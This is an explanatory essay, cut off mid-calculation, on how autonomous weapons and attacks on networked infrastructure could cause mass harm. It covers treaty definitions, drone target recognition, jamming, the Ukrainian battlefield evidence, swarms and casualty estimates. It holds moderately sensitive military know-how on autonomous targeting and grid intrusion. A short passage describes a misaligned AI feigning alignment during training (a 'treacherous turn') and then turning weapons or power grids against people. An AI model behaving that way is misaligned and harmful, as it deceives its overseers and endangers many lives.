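# Autonomous weapons and networked infrastructure as ways AI could cause mass harm

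## What the concern is and what its terms mean

Autonomous weapons and attacks on computer-controlled infrastructure are two ways artificial intelligence could contribute to mass harm, meaning many deaths or the loss of essential services to a large population. A person or state can use AI to act on a scale or with a skill they would otherwise lack, so neither kind of harm requires an AI with purposes of its own. Accidents can also happen in both cases.

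One way AI could cause mass harm is through autonomous weapons, which are machines that choose whom or what to attack. The best-known depiction of them is "Slaughterbots", a short fictional film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed at a United Nations meeting in 2017. In the film, swarms of drones recognise and kill activists and politicians, and a manufacturer claims that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, pointed out some years ago in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that several armed forces were already developing drones that work together and weapons that pick their own targets, the two components of such swarms.

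The infrastructure route to mass harm is an attack on the computers that operate physical equipment. For example, an intruder could get into an electricity company's network and open the circuit breakers, the switches that cut power, at several substations. The homes those substations supply would lose power, and if the outage outlasted the backup supply, the pumps that bring them water would stop too. AI might help the intruder find a way in, and might also carry out much of the attack as an AI agent, a system that plans and takes a series of actions with software tools.

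### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human input. Its appearance is irrelevant, and it need not contain AI, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews points out in its account of the debate. The person who activates it may know what kind of target it will strike but not which one, when, or where.

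Governments have argued for more than a decade over how to define autonomous weapons, mostly in a UN body called the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Identifying roughly means sorting what the sensors pick up into kinds, such as tanks and trucks. Selecting means settling on a particular one, and engaging means attacking it. Under the draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

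The convention's 128 member states agreed a final, non-binding text on 5 September 2026, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote part of the text's definition, which now requires a system to be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so with deadly effect. The December wording did not include the condition about deadly effect, which at first sight narrows the definition a good deal.

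It narrows rather little on the chair's reading. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript of a session shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of attack, and that the system's purpose or primary function is irrelevant. A weapon that could kill would then count even when its user aims it at an empty vehicle. Lundgren and Wood object that this covers too much, because a system that attacks only objects is still capable of killing if debris from what it hits falls on a town.

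The chair also explained that a weapon falls within the definition if attackers give it a category of target, such as armoured vehicles, and it selects which ones to hit. If the attackers have instead picked out one particular formation, they have determined a "specific group of targets", and by implication a weapon that attacks only that formation falls outside the definition. The chair called the whole text a working characterization, which states may revise as the talks continue.

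The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had supported the definition in the draft of July 2026, calling it "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It also proposed a ban on any such weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile (the set of characteristics the weapon treats as marking a target) represents people. So for the ICRC the definition covers weapons against both tanks and people, but this proposed ban would apply only to weapons against people.

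Sari (2026) objects to the verb "select", arguing that selection in military doctrine is a process of several stages that narrows a pool of candidates by operational and legal criteria, and that people carry out some of those stages even when the weapon is genuinely autonomous. Sari would therefore base the definition on how work is divided between operator and system. This seems right as a description, and it explains why borderline cases keep turning up. But it does little to settle the practical question of whether a person or the machine chooses the particular thing that the weapon hits.

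Autonomous weapons differ from most related systems in who or what chooses the target and decides to attack. A remotely operated drone has no crew aboard, but a person chooses its target and attacks over a data link. *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (roughly "Who decides to fire?"), an article from Al Bayan in the United Arab Emirates, describes an armed drone that flies to its destination automatically while a human operator watches the camera feed, picks the target and gives the order. If AI only helps such a drone navigate, the operator still decides whether to attack.

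A typical guided missile steers itself towards a target that a person has already picked. Similarly, terminal guidance software steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has chosen. This ability alone does not make either one an autonomous weapon. However, Lundgren and Wood note that anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions, have existed for decades and fit the usual definition, as do systems that intercept incoming missiles.

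Landmines are hard to classify. A mine has a kind of sensor and explodes without an operator's approval, and Lundgren and Wood count it among the weapons that the usual definition covers. The ICRC's phrase about presence, proximity or contact even echoes the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. But a simple mine stays where someone put it and explodes when anyone triggers its fuse, whether a soldier or a child. The newer weapons compare sensor data with a target profile, and many can travel in search of a match. It makes sense to treat mines separately because of this difference and because they have their own treaties, but the separation is mainly for convenience.

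The number of drones used does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves, not just many drones launched together. A person can still make every decision to attack when a swarm is used, and a single drone can be an autonomous weapon.

Whether a country has autonomous weapons depends largely on how its government defines them. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as ones "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Under that definition, hardly any country would have had them. Lundgren and Wood criticise the British definition for this reason, but they also think the usual one is too broad, because read literally it could cover a chatbot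 that picks people online and posts messages tailored to them. They propose a broad base definition, limited to machine-based weapons, to which users add whatever details their purpose requires.

### What makes infrastructure "smart"

Smart infrastructure means power, water, transport and industrial systems that people monitor and control through computer networks. These systems don't have to use AI, so the term includes a water utility with remote sensors and twenty-year-old software.

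The computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology of an office. An intruder in the office network can do harm by reading email or locking billing records, but an intruder in the OT can control the equipment itself, for example by moving a valve.

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the work at the lowest level of such a system. A PLC is a small industrial computer that operates equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers by repeating a short cycle, typically many times a second. In a water tower, for example, a sensor measures the level in the tank, and the PLC compares the reading with a low mark and a high mark set in its program. It switches the pump on below the low mark and off above the high mark. A supervisory system above the controllers collects readings from many sites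 and shows them on screens in a control room, where an operator can change a setting or send a command.

Controllers of this kind worked for a long time without any outside connection, and anyone who wanted to change the program had to go to the plant. With network connections, a few people can now watch over hundreds of pumping stations, and an engineer can fix a fault at night from home. The same connections can also let an intruder change the program from far away. A controller cannot by itself distinguish a properly formed command sent by the engineer from one sent by someone who has stolen the engineer's password.

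Damage can also spread to systems the intruder never entered. In a cascading failure, one failure overloads or disconnects other parts of a system, which then fail too. When a power line fails, its current shifts to the neighbouring lines. If those are already close to their limits, automatic protection may disconnect them as well, and the load shifts again. Failures also spread between services, because water treatment, telephone networks and fuel pumps all run on electricity.

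### How much harm is mass harm

There is no agreed numerical threshold for mass harm. The nearest official term is "weapon of mass destruction". Kallenborn reports in his Modern War Institute article that Seth Carus reviewed the term's definitions and found twenty in use by the US government alone. Kallenborn wants the term to cover armed, fully autonomous drone swarms, partly because a swarm could be made large enough to exceed any casualty threshold, whether one thousand or two thousand.

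AI legislation has set a much lower threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. The governor signed the act on the basis of amendments modelled on California's law, so the figure of 100 belongs to the earlier version. Both laws concern large AI models, so an autonomous weapon that ran on a small image-recognition program would fall outside California's definition no matter how many people it killed.

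Writers on the long-term risks of AI use "catastrophic" for harm on a much larger scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. It reserves "existential" for events from which humanity could never recover its full potential. "Catastrophic" can therefore mean 51 casualties in a statute and 800 million people affected in a textbook, so a claim about mass harm is hard to assess without a number.

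Four rungs are enough to sort most such claims by the deaths they involve:

- Hundreds, as in the crash of a large airliner.
- Thousands. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people.
- Hundreds of thousands. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed roughly 230,000.
- Most of humanity, which today means more than four billion people and has no precedent.

The rungs are very unevenly spaced. The third and fourth differ by a factor of at least ten thousand, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which Grey and Segerie say killed 50 to 100 million people, falls between them. An argument that a weapon could move from the first rung to the second, for instance because an attacker could buy ten times as many drones, gives little reason to think it could reach the fourth.

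The ladder measures only deaths. Lost services need a separate measure of how many people lose which services and for how long, and the two measures can diverge widely. A million households might lose electricity for one evening without any deaths, but losing power or water for a month in winter could kill many people.

### Three causes of harm

Harm from an autonomous weapon or a blackout can have different causes. Misuse is harm that a person or state intends and uses AI to cause. The term covers both lawful and unlawful harm, so it includes an army's use of autonomous weapons to kill enemy soldiers, even when the attack is lawful.

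Malfunction is harm that nobody intended, caused by error, faulty design or unforeseen interaction. It can happen even when every component works to specification. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon with that type of bus in its target profile could strike it after the soldiers have gone. In infrastructure, software that balances a power grid could misread a faulty sensor and disconnect a healthy line.

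Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than the ones people intended. The boundary with malfunction is blurry, since both produce results nobody wanted, but a misaligned system may be pursuing the wrong goal very competently. A mild form is specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

Grey and Segerie divide the field somewhat differently, into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks that arise as AI spreads through society, and they treat accidents as making all three worse. For weapons and control systems, it is more useful to treat malfunction as a separate category, because they can fail in ways that have nothing to do with goals. Grey and Segerie also warn that most real risks will combine several causes. For example, if a state deliberately sends out an autonomous weapon and it hits the wrong people, the harm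 may involve both misuse and malfunction.

A misaligned general intelligence is a hypothetical AI system, at least as capable as people across most tasks, that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the usual account, its makers train it towards one objective but it ends up with another. It need not be hostile to harm people, who may stand in its way or hold resources it could use. Grey and Segerie describe a variant, the "treacherous turn", in which the system appears to share its makers' aims during training and reveals different priorities only once it is deployed and capable enough to act on them. The worst outcome would be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, which puts this scenario on or near the top rung. Such a system might use weapons or power grids to attack people. The purpose of the attack would then come from the system, whereas in misuse it comes from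 people.

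## How a weapon finds and attacks a target without an operator

Whoever activates an autonomous weapon gives it an area to search and a description of what to attack. The weapon then has to reach the area, detect something that fits the description, keep track of it and strike. Software can now do each of these tasks, though some much better than others. In Ukraine, where most of the public evidence comes from, a person still does at least one of them in nearly every attack, usually choosing the target.

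The fullest public account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote it, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Manufacturers have reasons to overstate how well their products work, so it seems best to treat the report's figures as informed estimates.

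### Activation and the flight out

The area might be a stretch of front line marked on a map. The target description is typically a recognition program trained on labelled pictures, together with a list of the kinds of object the weapon may attack. The weapon's targets therefore depend on the pictures as much as on the list. If army trucks and delivery trucks were given the same label, a weapon set to attack "trucks" cannot tell them apart.

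People do most of the mission planning. An operator of the long-range drones that Ukraine sends against Russian oil refineries told CSIS that he receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, with satellite images and details of air defences. The route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to keep the drone away from those defences.

To find its way, a drone normally uses satellite signals, but these are so faint near the ground that a jammer can drown them out. Without them, software can estimate how far the drone has travelled from its height and how far the ground has moved across the camera picture. Small errors add up, so a drift of 1 percent of the distance flown would put the drone 100 metres off course after 10 kilometres and 2 kilometres off after 200. The software can correct the drift by matching the camera picture against stored satellite images. Dnes.bg,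 a Bulgarian news site, reported in August 2026 that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, had told Business Insider that some systems already fly their routes this way without human input.

Ground robots are further behind. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade tested robots with AI navigation in late August 2026, on a combat mission whose route took 17 hours. The manufacturer calls it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. But the company is still working on robots that can keep moving without an operator, communications or satellite positioning, an ability most of its customers' missions would need.

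A person usually watches the flight and can take the controls. One specialist interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, expected operators to stay for the medium term at least. He worried that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

### Detection and false matches

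CSIS divides target recognition into detecting, classifying and tracking. The software first detects a patch of the image that might matter, then classifies it, for example as a tank, and usually attaches a score to its answer. Whoever sets up the weapon chooses how high the score must be before a patch counts as a target. Requiring a higher score reduces false matches but misses more real targets, and no setting eliminates both errors.

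According to CSIS, the distance at which Ukrainian software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. Fog, snow, darkness and dense streets make recognition worse. The report is slightly inconsistent about deception. It describes the software as countering decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but elsewhere lists inflatable tanks and camouflage among the things that confuse the software. Both could well be true at different times, since each side changes its tricks and developers then have to retrain the software on new footage.

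For now, AI target recognition mostly helps a person who is also looking for the target. The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*, a 2026 profile of Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, describes AI as most useful for tasks such as helping a pilot spot a camouflaged tank in a forest. The pilot then judges whether it is a tank and whether it is worth attacking.

That judgement matters most where real targets are rare, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose 10,000 people are in an area and 50 of them are combatants. A classifier catches 95 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else:

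- Right flags: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, or about 48.
- Wrong flags: 0.01 × 9,950 = 99.5, or about 100.

A weapon that attacked everyone the classifier flagged would pick the wrong person about two times in three. Yet the developer could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy, because the classifier sorts about 9,900 of the 10,000 people correctly.

If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were combatants, as might be the case along a front line, the same classifier would produce 4,750 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so 99 percent of its flags would be correct. An army could therefore infer little from a weapon's good record at the front about how it would perform in a town. To get nine flags in ten right in the first area, the developer would have to cut the share of non-combatants it wrongly flags from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent.

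Published error rates are easy to misread for the same reason. CSIS gives a false positive rate of 1.6 percent for a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles. The report does not specify whether 1.6 percent of alarms are false, which would be excellent, or 1.6 percent of harmless sounds set off an alarm, in which case nearly every alarm on a night with few attacks would be false.

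A second check helps only if it can fail in a different way from the first. Another frame of the same farmer carrying the same spade will probably produce the same mistake. A human reviewer who rejected nine in ten of the wrong flags and kept all the right ones would leave about 10 wrong flags and 48 right ones. That is far better, but about one in six of the remaining flags would still be wrong. Identifying people as targets is also harder than identifying vehicles. A tank is recognizable whoever is inside it, but a picture of a person often contains nothing that would show whether they are a combatant.

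### Tracking, the decision and the attack

Once the software has a target, it looks for the same pattern in the next frame, near where the target's speed and direction should have taken it. It repeats the search many times a second. Tracking tends to fail when the target goes behind trees, or when it passes something similar and the software follows that instead.

Military writers use two phrases for a person's part in the decision to attack. With a human "in the loop", the system attacks only if a person orders it to. With a human "on the loop", the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can step in. If the communications link between the person and the system fails, a system that needs an order will not attack, but one that attacks unless stopped will go ahead, because the person can no longer stop it.

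In Ukraine, a person normally gives the order to attack, shortly before impact. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight that its reporter watched. The pilot steered an unarmed drone with a control stick and selected an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. His monitor flashed red when the software locked on. He let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. On this model, the software takes over for the last 500 metres. The makers told NPR that people always select the target, which makes this terminal guidance rather than an autonomous weapon.

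The percentage of a weapon's work that is automated can mislead, because the remainder may include the decision to attack. According to Dnes.bg, the Ukrainian defence ministry announced in June 2026 that a company had automated 95 percent of the work of an interceptor, a drone that destroys other drones. The system identifies, tracks and intercepts the enemy drone, but a person still picks the target and gives the order.

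Terminal guidance seems to make strikes much more likely to succeed. According to CSIS, around 10 to 20 percent of strikes succeed without it and around 70 to 80 percent succeed with it. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures are estimates from experience, not results from a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same kinds of target with and without the software.

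The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so the software would only about double their rate. Much of its value comes from replacing skill, since soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. It also saves drones. CSIS found that one or two are often enough for a target that used to take eight or nine.

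A hit in these figures means that the drone struck within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius". It will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily at a weak point. The pilot can still adjust its course slightly towards one if the link survives, but without the link can neither do this nor call off the attack, even if the vehicle turns out to be the wrong one.

It is unclear how many drones have this software. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted to raise the share from 0.5 percent to at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. The share does not seem to have risen quickly. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, found in June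 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. By August 2026 Zhluktenko was saying that many Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target.

### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A remotely operated drone needs a radio link to send video to its pilot and receive commands. A jammer can disrupt this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The jammer has an advantage towards the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to the jammer protecting the target. Radio power falls at least with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 5 kilometres away and an equally strong jammer is 500 metres away, the pilot's signal reaches the drone with at most a hundredth of the jammer's power.

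Ukrainian jammers frequently cut off Ukraine's own drones from their pilots. Even without jamming, the last stretch of the flight is the hardest for a remote pilot. As the drone descends, a hill or a row of houses may block the signal. CSIS also reports delays of two to three seconds on the link, in which time a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target before the drone loses its link. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that Russian units use to protect valuable equipment have a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. If the pilot locks on from further away than that, the drone can keep tracking the target after jamming cuts the link.

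If jamming reaches further out, a pilot may lose the picture several kilometres from the target, before he has found it and can lock on. The army can then give up the attack, use a link that is harder to jam, such as a fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds behind it, or let the software search for the target. If the software does the searching, the last thing a person approves is an area and a kind of target instead of a particular vehicle, and the drone has become an autonomous weapon. An army could end up with such weapons by fixing one radio problem after another, without ever deciding that it wanted them.

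A weapon that might be jammed can still be designed to require a person's approval before it attacks. Dnes.bg describes a Latvian-made interceptor that finds and follows its target with AI but waits for a person to confirm the attack, and destroys itself if it loses its link. Its makers accepted that jamming would prevent some interceptions, which is probably an easier choice for a country at peace.

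Two other pressures are a shortage of soldiers and the need for speed. Russia's forces are much larger than Ukraine's, and CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian commanders that machines should replace people in direct combat. The head of the company whose drone NPR watched argued that Russian systems might decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days, and that Ukraine would lose if it refused to use AI for decisions in its own defence. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells such systems. The argument is fairly strong for defence against fast incoming weapons, but much weaker for an attack on a truck, where a few seconds of human thought rarely make a difference as long as the link holds.

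### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine so far

In March 2025 CSIS found that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", mainly because AI was not good enough. When Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024, they used dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered all the robots remotely. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only robots and drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warned that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

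The attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 is harder to classify. Ukraine smuggled drones close to the bases in trucks and said that they hit 41 aircraft. It also said that when some drones lost their signal, AI kept them on their planned routes and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. People clearly chose the bases, but Ukraine's account leaves open whether they also assigned particular aircraft to particular drones or only told the software what kind of aircraft to look for. The drones would have acted as autonomous weapons only in the second case.

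New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a much clearer case. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told the magazine about a one-off test with ten drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. According to Inshe TV, a Ukrainian site that relayed the story, the drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to what the developers called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. There was no video and no link to an operator. The unit later sent piloted drones, which found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

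The story is believable because the separate pieces of software could do everything it requires, but the evidence for it is thin. Kokhanovskyy was not there, and the defence ministry did not answer questions. He places the test in a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but the well-known one around Bakhmut was in 2023, not 2024. Nobody filmed the attacks, and on a busy front something else might have killed the soldiers before the piloted drones arrived.

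Ukraine's official position is that it has no such weapons. The Ukrainian site Glavcom reports that the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of interception and requires a person to identify and confirm the target. This is more plausible than the claim in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the country prohibits AI at that stage, which cannot be literally right because the ministry itself promotes drones that guide themselves to the target. Kokhanovskyy said the government was discussing with manufacturers whether to loosen the ministry's rule.

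Russia seems to have gone further. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, a Russian attack drone that identifies and selects targets by itself, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Bondar later concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous system in combat, and discussed this on The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. On 24 August 2026, Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* cited a New York Times report that such a drone had killed three people in July. Experts believed these were the first deaths caused by Russia without a human in the loop.

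It is hard to prove from the outside that a drone selected its own target, because it leaves much the same wreckage as one that a pilot locked on to the target a few seconds before the strike. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons that work with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video to settle the question.

*Defining Autonomy*, a more recent CSIS paper by Bondar and Matt Mande written after early June 2026, appears to contradict itself on this point. It states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" but also that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true if they use different standards. The paper defines genuine autonomy as the ability to receive a goal and work out the rest, including the route and the method of attack. A crude drone that flies to a fixed area and attacks the first thing its software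 classifies as a vehicle would not meet that standard. It would still be an autonomous weapon in the sense that matters here, and its crudeness makes it more dangerous to bystanders.

The March 2025 finding therefore now needs qualification. The evidence by late 2026 suggests that both armies use terminal guidance with human-selected targets, and that a small number of attacks have probably gone ahead with no person choosing the target. A Ukrainian defence official told AP in April 2026 that the aim was efficiency and not "100% autonomy", but Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, according to NPR.

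One of the newest Ukrainian systems automates a different part of the flight. *Multi-drone control* (2026), announced by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine on 6 November, describes how one operator manages a group of drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates a route for each drone so that none collide. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite positioning. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. So far the ministry has described using the system to deliver supplies, not to attack, and says that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

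Here, software flies the weapon most of the way and a person finishes the attack, which is roughly the reverse of terminal guidance. An army that combined the two would need a person only in the middle, to choose the target. If it then used recognition software for that as well, it would have an autonomous weapon. CSIS observed in 2025 that the separate functions had not yet been combined into one process. They remain separate partly because of reliability problems and partly because of the rule that a person must confirm the target.

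### Several drones and one operator

If some drones in a swarm fail, the others detect the loss and redistribute the work among themselves. The hundreds of drones that form a moving picture in a light show also look coordinated, but each follows a path and timetable that a designer wrote beforehand, so if ten fail, the picture has ten holes. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* warns that people often apply the word "autonomous" to systems that only carry out pre-programmed steps. People often misuse "swarm" in the same way.

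Drones share tasks somewhat like bidders in an auction. Suppose three drones have to search three strips of a field. Each estimates how long it would take to reach and search each strip, then they exchange estimates and divide the strips to keep the total time lowest. When one finds something, the drones run the auction again, with "look more closely" or "attack" as a new task. They also exchange positions and planned paths to avoid collisions, and each adjusts its path if another comes too close.

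Drones need to communicate to coordinate an attack, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the group, from 45 for ten drones to 4,950 for a hundred. Designers therefore tend to let each drone exchange messages only with its neighbours. Information then takes time to cross the group, so different drones may be working from different information.

Losing contact causes the worst confusion. If one of the three drones stops transmitting, the other two cannot tell whether it has crashed or is only out of contact. Treating it as crashed may send two drones after one target, while treating it as still working may leave its strip unsearched. The designers have to choose a rule in advance, and for armed drones the rule must also cover cases where the operator's order to stop reaches only some of them. The drones are usually closer to one another than to the operator, so the links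 between them are harder to jam. In a jammed area, the swarm might therefore keep coordinating after the operator has lost contact with it.

When drones share classifications, they also spread mistakes. If one drone classifies a tractor as a gun and passes this on, others may attack the tractor without checking it themselves.

In March 2025, CSIS found that real swarms were still small experiments, and that no drones in the field communicated, made decisions and adapted together. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) mentions swarming among the methods Ukraine used to retake territory in the spring and summer of 2026, but gives no numbers and does not explain what information the drones shared. Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones in the "Terminator" test a small swarm. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they exchanged information, so they may have been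 ten separate autonomous weapons. The ministry's multi-drone control is not clearly a swarm either, because the system plans the routes centrally and a person finishes each flight.

An army that wants to use many drones at once currently needs even more people to run them. CSIS counts three to six people for a single small drone on a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission: a pilot, someone who monitors the sensors and jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack.

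Automating the flight to the target lets one operator handle more drones, up to a point. Suppose a flight takes 20 minutes and the operator steers for the last two. One operator could handle ten drones if they arrive one after another, but only one if they all arrive together. Terminal guidance automates this steering too, but the operator still has to choose each target. If each choice takes 30 seconds, one person needs 50 minutes to approve attacks by a hundred drones, longer than many small drones can stay in the air.

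An army could instead put a person on the loop, able to stop attacks but not required to approve them. If a hundred drones found their targets within the same minute, the person would have 0.6 seconds for each one, which is too little time to tell a farmer from a soldier in a blurred picture. So as long as people actually check each target, the number of trained people an army has limits how many attacks it can make at once, however many drones it buys.

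## How many people autonomous weapons could kill

An army whose weapons attack without anyone checking the targets can make more attacks without adding people. Since about 2015, Stuart Russell and others have made what they call the scalability argument, that deaths can therefore grow with the number of weapons rather than the number of people willing to kill.

*10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a ban, compares autonomous weapons with guns. An army that buys twice as many rifles cannot do twice as much harm unless it also recruits twice as many soldiers, but one person could activate a swarm of any size. Russell calls such weapons "scalable", a term he takes from computing. A search engine can answer twice as many queries if its owner buys twice as many computers, without hiring twice as many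 staff.

The argument is about small, cheap weapons. An automated tank would need no crew but would still cost most of what a crewed one does. Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that a new M1A2 tank cost around $9 million and that there were far cheaper ways to flatten a city or kill its inhabitants.

Needing a willing person behind each weapon does limit killing, and full autonomy would remove most of that limit. The argument is sound to that extent, but it doesn't follow that autonomous weapons could kill many more people before reaching another limit. Most of the disagreement is about how close that next limit is.

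### The main claims

Russell (2022) recalls trying to appeal to governments' self-interest, and not only their morals, when he addressed a UN meeting in Geneva in 2015. He argued that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction, which no government should want its enemies to have. The American and British diplomats were unmoved, so he and a film company made *Slaughterbots* with funding from the Future of Life Institute.

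The film alternates between a manufacturer's sales pitch and news of attacks that nobody can trace, including attacks on the US Congress and university students. The weapon is a tiny quadcopter that recognises a face, flies up to it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the pitch was real. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), the full study behind Kallenborn's shorter article for the Modern War Institute.

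In Russell's scenario, a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish carries three grams of explosive. He suggests that a regular shipping container could hold a million of them, though he calls this speculative. They would barely fit. A 40-foot container holds roughly 67 cubic metres, or 67 cubic centimetres per weapon, so the rotors would have to fold and there would be no room for packaging. War on the Rocks quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, making the same point about a million killer drones in the back of one truck.

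The largest claim comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, who write that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. Their footnote contains a slip. It gives each drone a space of 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres and calls this 16 cubic centimetres, but the product is 32. The corrected sum is:

- Ten billion drones: 10,000,000,000 × 32 cm³ = 320,000 m³.
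- The hangar they cite: 76 × 180 × 19 m = about 260,000 m³.

The ten billion drones in the footnote would not fit in the hangar. Even packed without gaps, one drone for each of today's roughly 8.3 billion people would take up about 266,000 cubic metres, very slightly more than the hangar holds. A second hangar would hold the rest, so the error hardly matters to the argument.

Their inference from the volume, that someone could build such an arsenal quickly and in secret, is more doubtful. At an assumed ten grams each, 8.3 billion drones would weigh 83,000 tonnes, nearly as much as a large aircraft carrier. Each would need a battery, a camera and a processor, and the world makes only about 1.2 billion smartphones a year. The bumblebee-sized robots that perform acrobatics in laboratories today mostly get their power through a wire. MacAskill and Moorhouse are describing a future in which AI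 has enormously sped up both technology and industry, and the claim is not absurd under that assumption, but it is not evidence of what anyone could build now.

Kallenborn considers three criteria that might distinguish weapons of mass destruction from other weapons: how much harm they do, whether they can spare civilians, and whether they kill by unusual means such as disease or radiation. He concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms qualify on the first two, because they pass any casualty threshold and could not, in the near term, reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

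Kallenborn's example is a swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles, but 10,000 piloted bombers would pass any threshold too, so passing one doesn't show that autonomy matters. He does argue that a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands would need autonomy, because one operator per attack drone would be infeasible. He also concedes that swarms are less lethal than the traditional weapons in the category.

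Russell fears autonomous weapons because they could be selective, killing all the males between 12 and 60 in a city or the members of one religious group, while Kallenborn fears them because they are indiscriminate. Both could be right, because some groups are easier to identify than combatants. A picture usually shows a man's sex and rough age even when it doesn't show whether he is a combatant, and Kallenborn himself notes that ethnic markers are often visible. Errors also matter much less to an attacker who is willing to kill people outside the target group.

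### From weapons to deaths

A simple product makes these claims easier to compare:

deaths = weapons launched × share surviving defences × share finding a person × share hitting × deaths per hit

Suppose an attacker launches 10,000 small weapons. Half get past the defences, half of those find somebody, 70 percent of those hit, and each hit kills one person:

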